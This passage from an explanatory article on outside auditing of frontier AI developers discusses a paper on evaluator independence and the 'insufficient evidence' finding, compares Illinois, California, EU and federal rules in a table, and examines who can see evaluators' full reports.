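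The paper also criticises IVOs' current focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It argues that this focus lets developers set the agenda and neglects the effects of AI used by schools, employers and hospitals. The paper's writers work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, and would probably benefit from a wider market for it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but they want evaluators to disclose interests of this kind.

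One of its most practical recommendations is that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid finding. Buck pointed out that if evaluators fill the gaps with their best guess, a developer that is doing badly gains by hiding it. If evaluators could report insufficient evidence instead, such a developer would at least get no certificate.

The developer could still benefit if an inconclusive finding has no consequences. An evaluator that had grown reluctant to criticise could also use this option to write "insufficient evidence" where it would once have written "fail", and the change would look like scientific caution. The paper proposes requiring a record of what the evaluator asked for and why, which would make this easier to detect. An evaluator that never requested the decisive logs couldn't then blame the developer for their absence.

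A binding arbitrator would decide disputes over access. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, as platforms can under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The paper cites a Michigan case to show what happens without such powers. The state's unemployment agency depended on an outside contractor for data about its software, and the agency's failure to supply complete and timely data impeded the state auditor's work.

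Kalkar and her co-authors admit that many of these institutions don't exist yet. They call for research on when, why and how evaluators can be swayed, including by their own cognitive biases and conditions in their organisations. They think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify.

### What the laws require

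Illinois, California, the European Union and the federal government have each approached outside evaluation differently. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Text | Status | Must a developer have an outside assessment? | Who oversees the assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year, for large developers | No designated licensing body |
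| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | A state agency, which can suspend or end an IVO's designation |
| California AB 1405 | Law since 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | No | A state agency, which can investigate complaints |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Usually, for signatories with the most capable models | No separate inspector of evaluators |
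| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 and not law as of October | Yes, every six months, for very large developers | The Department of Commerce would license them |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | The companies promise one | No common system |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must explain each way the developer has failed to comply with the law.

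The developer hires the auditor, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other. Owning shares would clearly break that rule, but it is less clear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would.

The law gives auditors stronger access rights than most voluntary agreements do. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what they publish under the law, though they can impose security and confidentiality measures. An Illinois auditor could therefore compare a developer's public account with its private one, as METR did in November.

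But much of the audit concerns whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is how DLA Piper (2026) interprets the law's reference to "internal controls". An auditor can be strict about a developer's compliance and never ask whether the framework covers the right dangers. A developer might find a vague framework easier to comply with than a demanding one.

The law also gives employees a way to raise concerns without going through an evaluator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal reporting system, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for the company's directors. An employee afraid to speak to Apollo or METR could use it, although the report would still go to the employer.

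**California.** Under SB 813, a state agency will designate IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees if payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must not depend on the company for its operations or management. Each year, it must report changes in its funding and governance to the agency and the legislature, which could help outsiders track its ties. Developers will have some influence on the system from the start, because the working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

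CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its system. That would have made a certificate valuable in court and given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

AB 1405 regulates individual auditors more closely. The bill's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) forbids people from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while they work on its audit. Anyone who had a material role in the subject of an audit within the previous 12 months can't work on that audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

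The law covers only audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law, so its restrictions may not apply to a voluntary review like METR's. Reports on covered audits must state what the auditor couldn't assess and where evidence was missing, which is close to the "insufficient evidence" finding.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, but the public may get only a summary.

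The federal FRONTIER AI Act has support from both parties but was still a bill in October. If Congress passes it, it might replace some state audits. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules that the state judges at least substantially equivalent to its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. This would address the Forum's worry about retaliatory litigation, but it would also protect an IVO that had been careless or too trusting. The White House accord creates no legal duty, and *Key Institutional Considerations* treats it as a continuation of self-regulation.

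### Who can see both the private and the public report

Anyone who wants to measure a publication gap needs both versions of an evaluator's report, and these laws give few people a right to them. Law firms disagree about what Illinois requires. DLA Piper reads the law as requiring the developer to redact the report and send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Skadden also describes a redacted copy. Crowell & Moring describes a public "high-level summary" and a copy of the report for the state on request. If DLA Piper is right, the officials who enforce the law will normally see no more of the report than the public does. They might be able to compare the full report with the public summary under Crowell & Moring's reading, provided that the copy they request is unredacted.

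In California, SB 813 requires IVOs to keep unredacted copies of their annual reports for five years, but those reports cover methods and funding, not what an IVO found at a developer. The EU's AI Office is in a better position than any American state because it may receive external evaluators' reports that the public never sees. However, a report the evaluator has already finished for the developer doesn't show what earlier drafts said.

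*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Under *Key Institutional Considerations*, the body that licenses IVOs would get every full report and its supporting record, while the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. That body could compare reports by the same IVO over many years, though the paper doesn't propose that it look for drift.

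AB 1405 contains a more limited version of this. The auditor gives the report to the audited company and must keep it, with the evidence behind it, for at least 10 years. If somebody reports misconduct, the state agency can obtain the information it needs to investigate. The auditor's employees are the people most likely to know that a finding was softened, and the law forbids the auditor to punish them for saying so.
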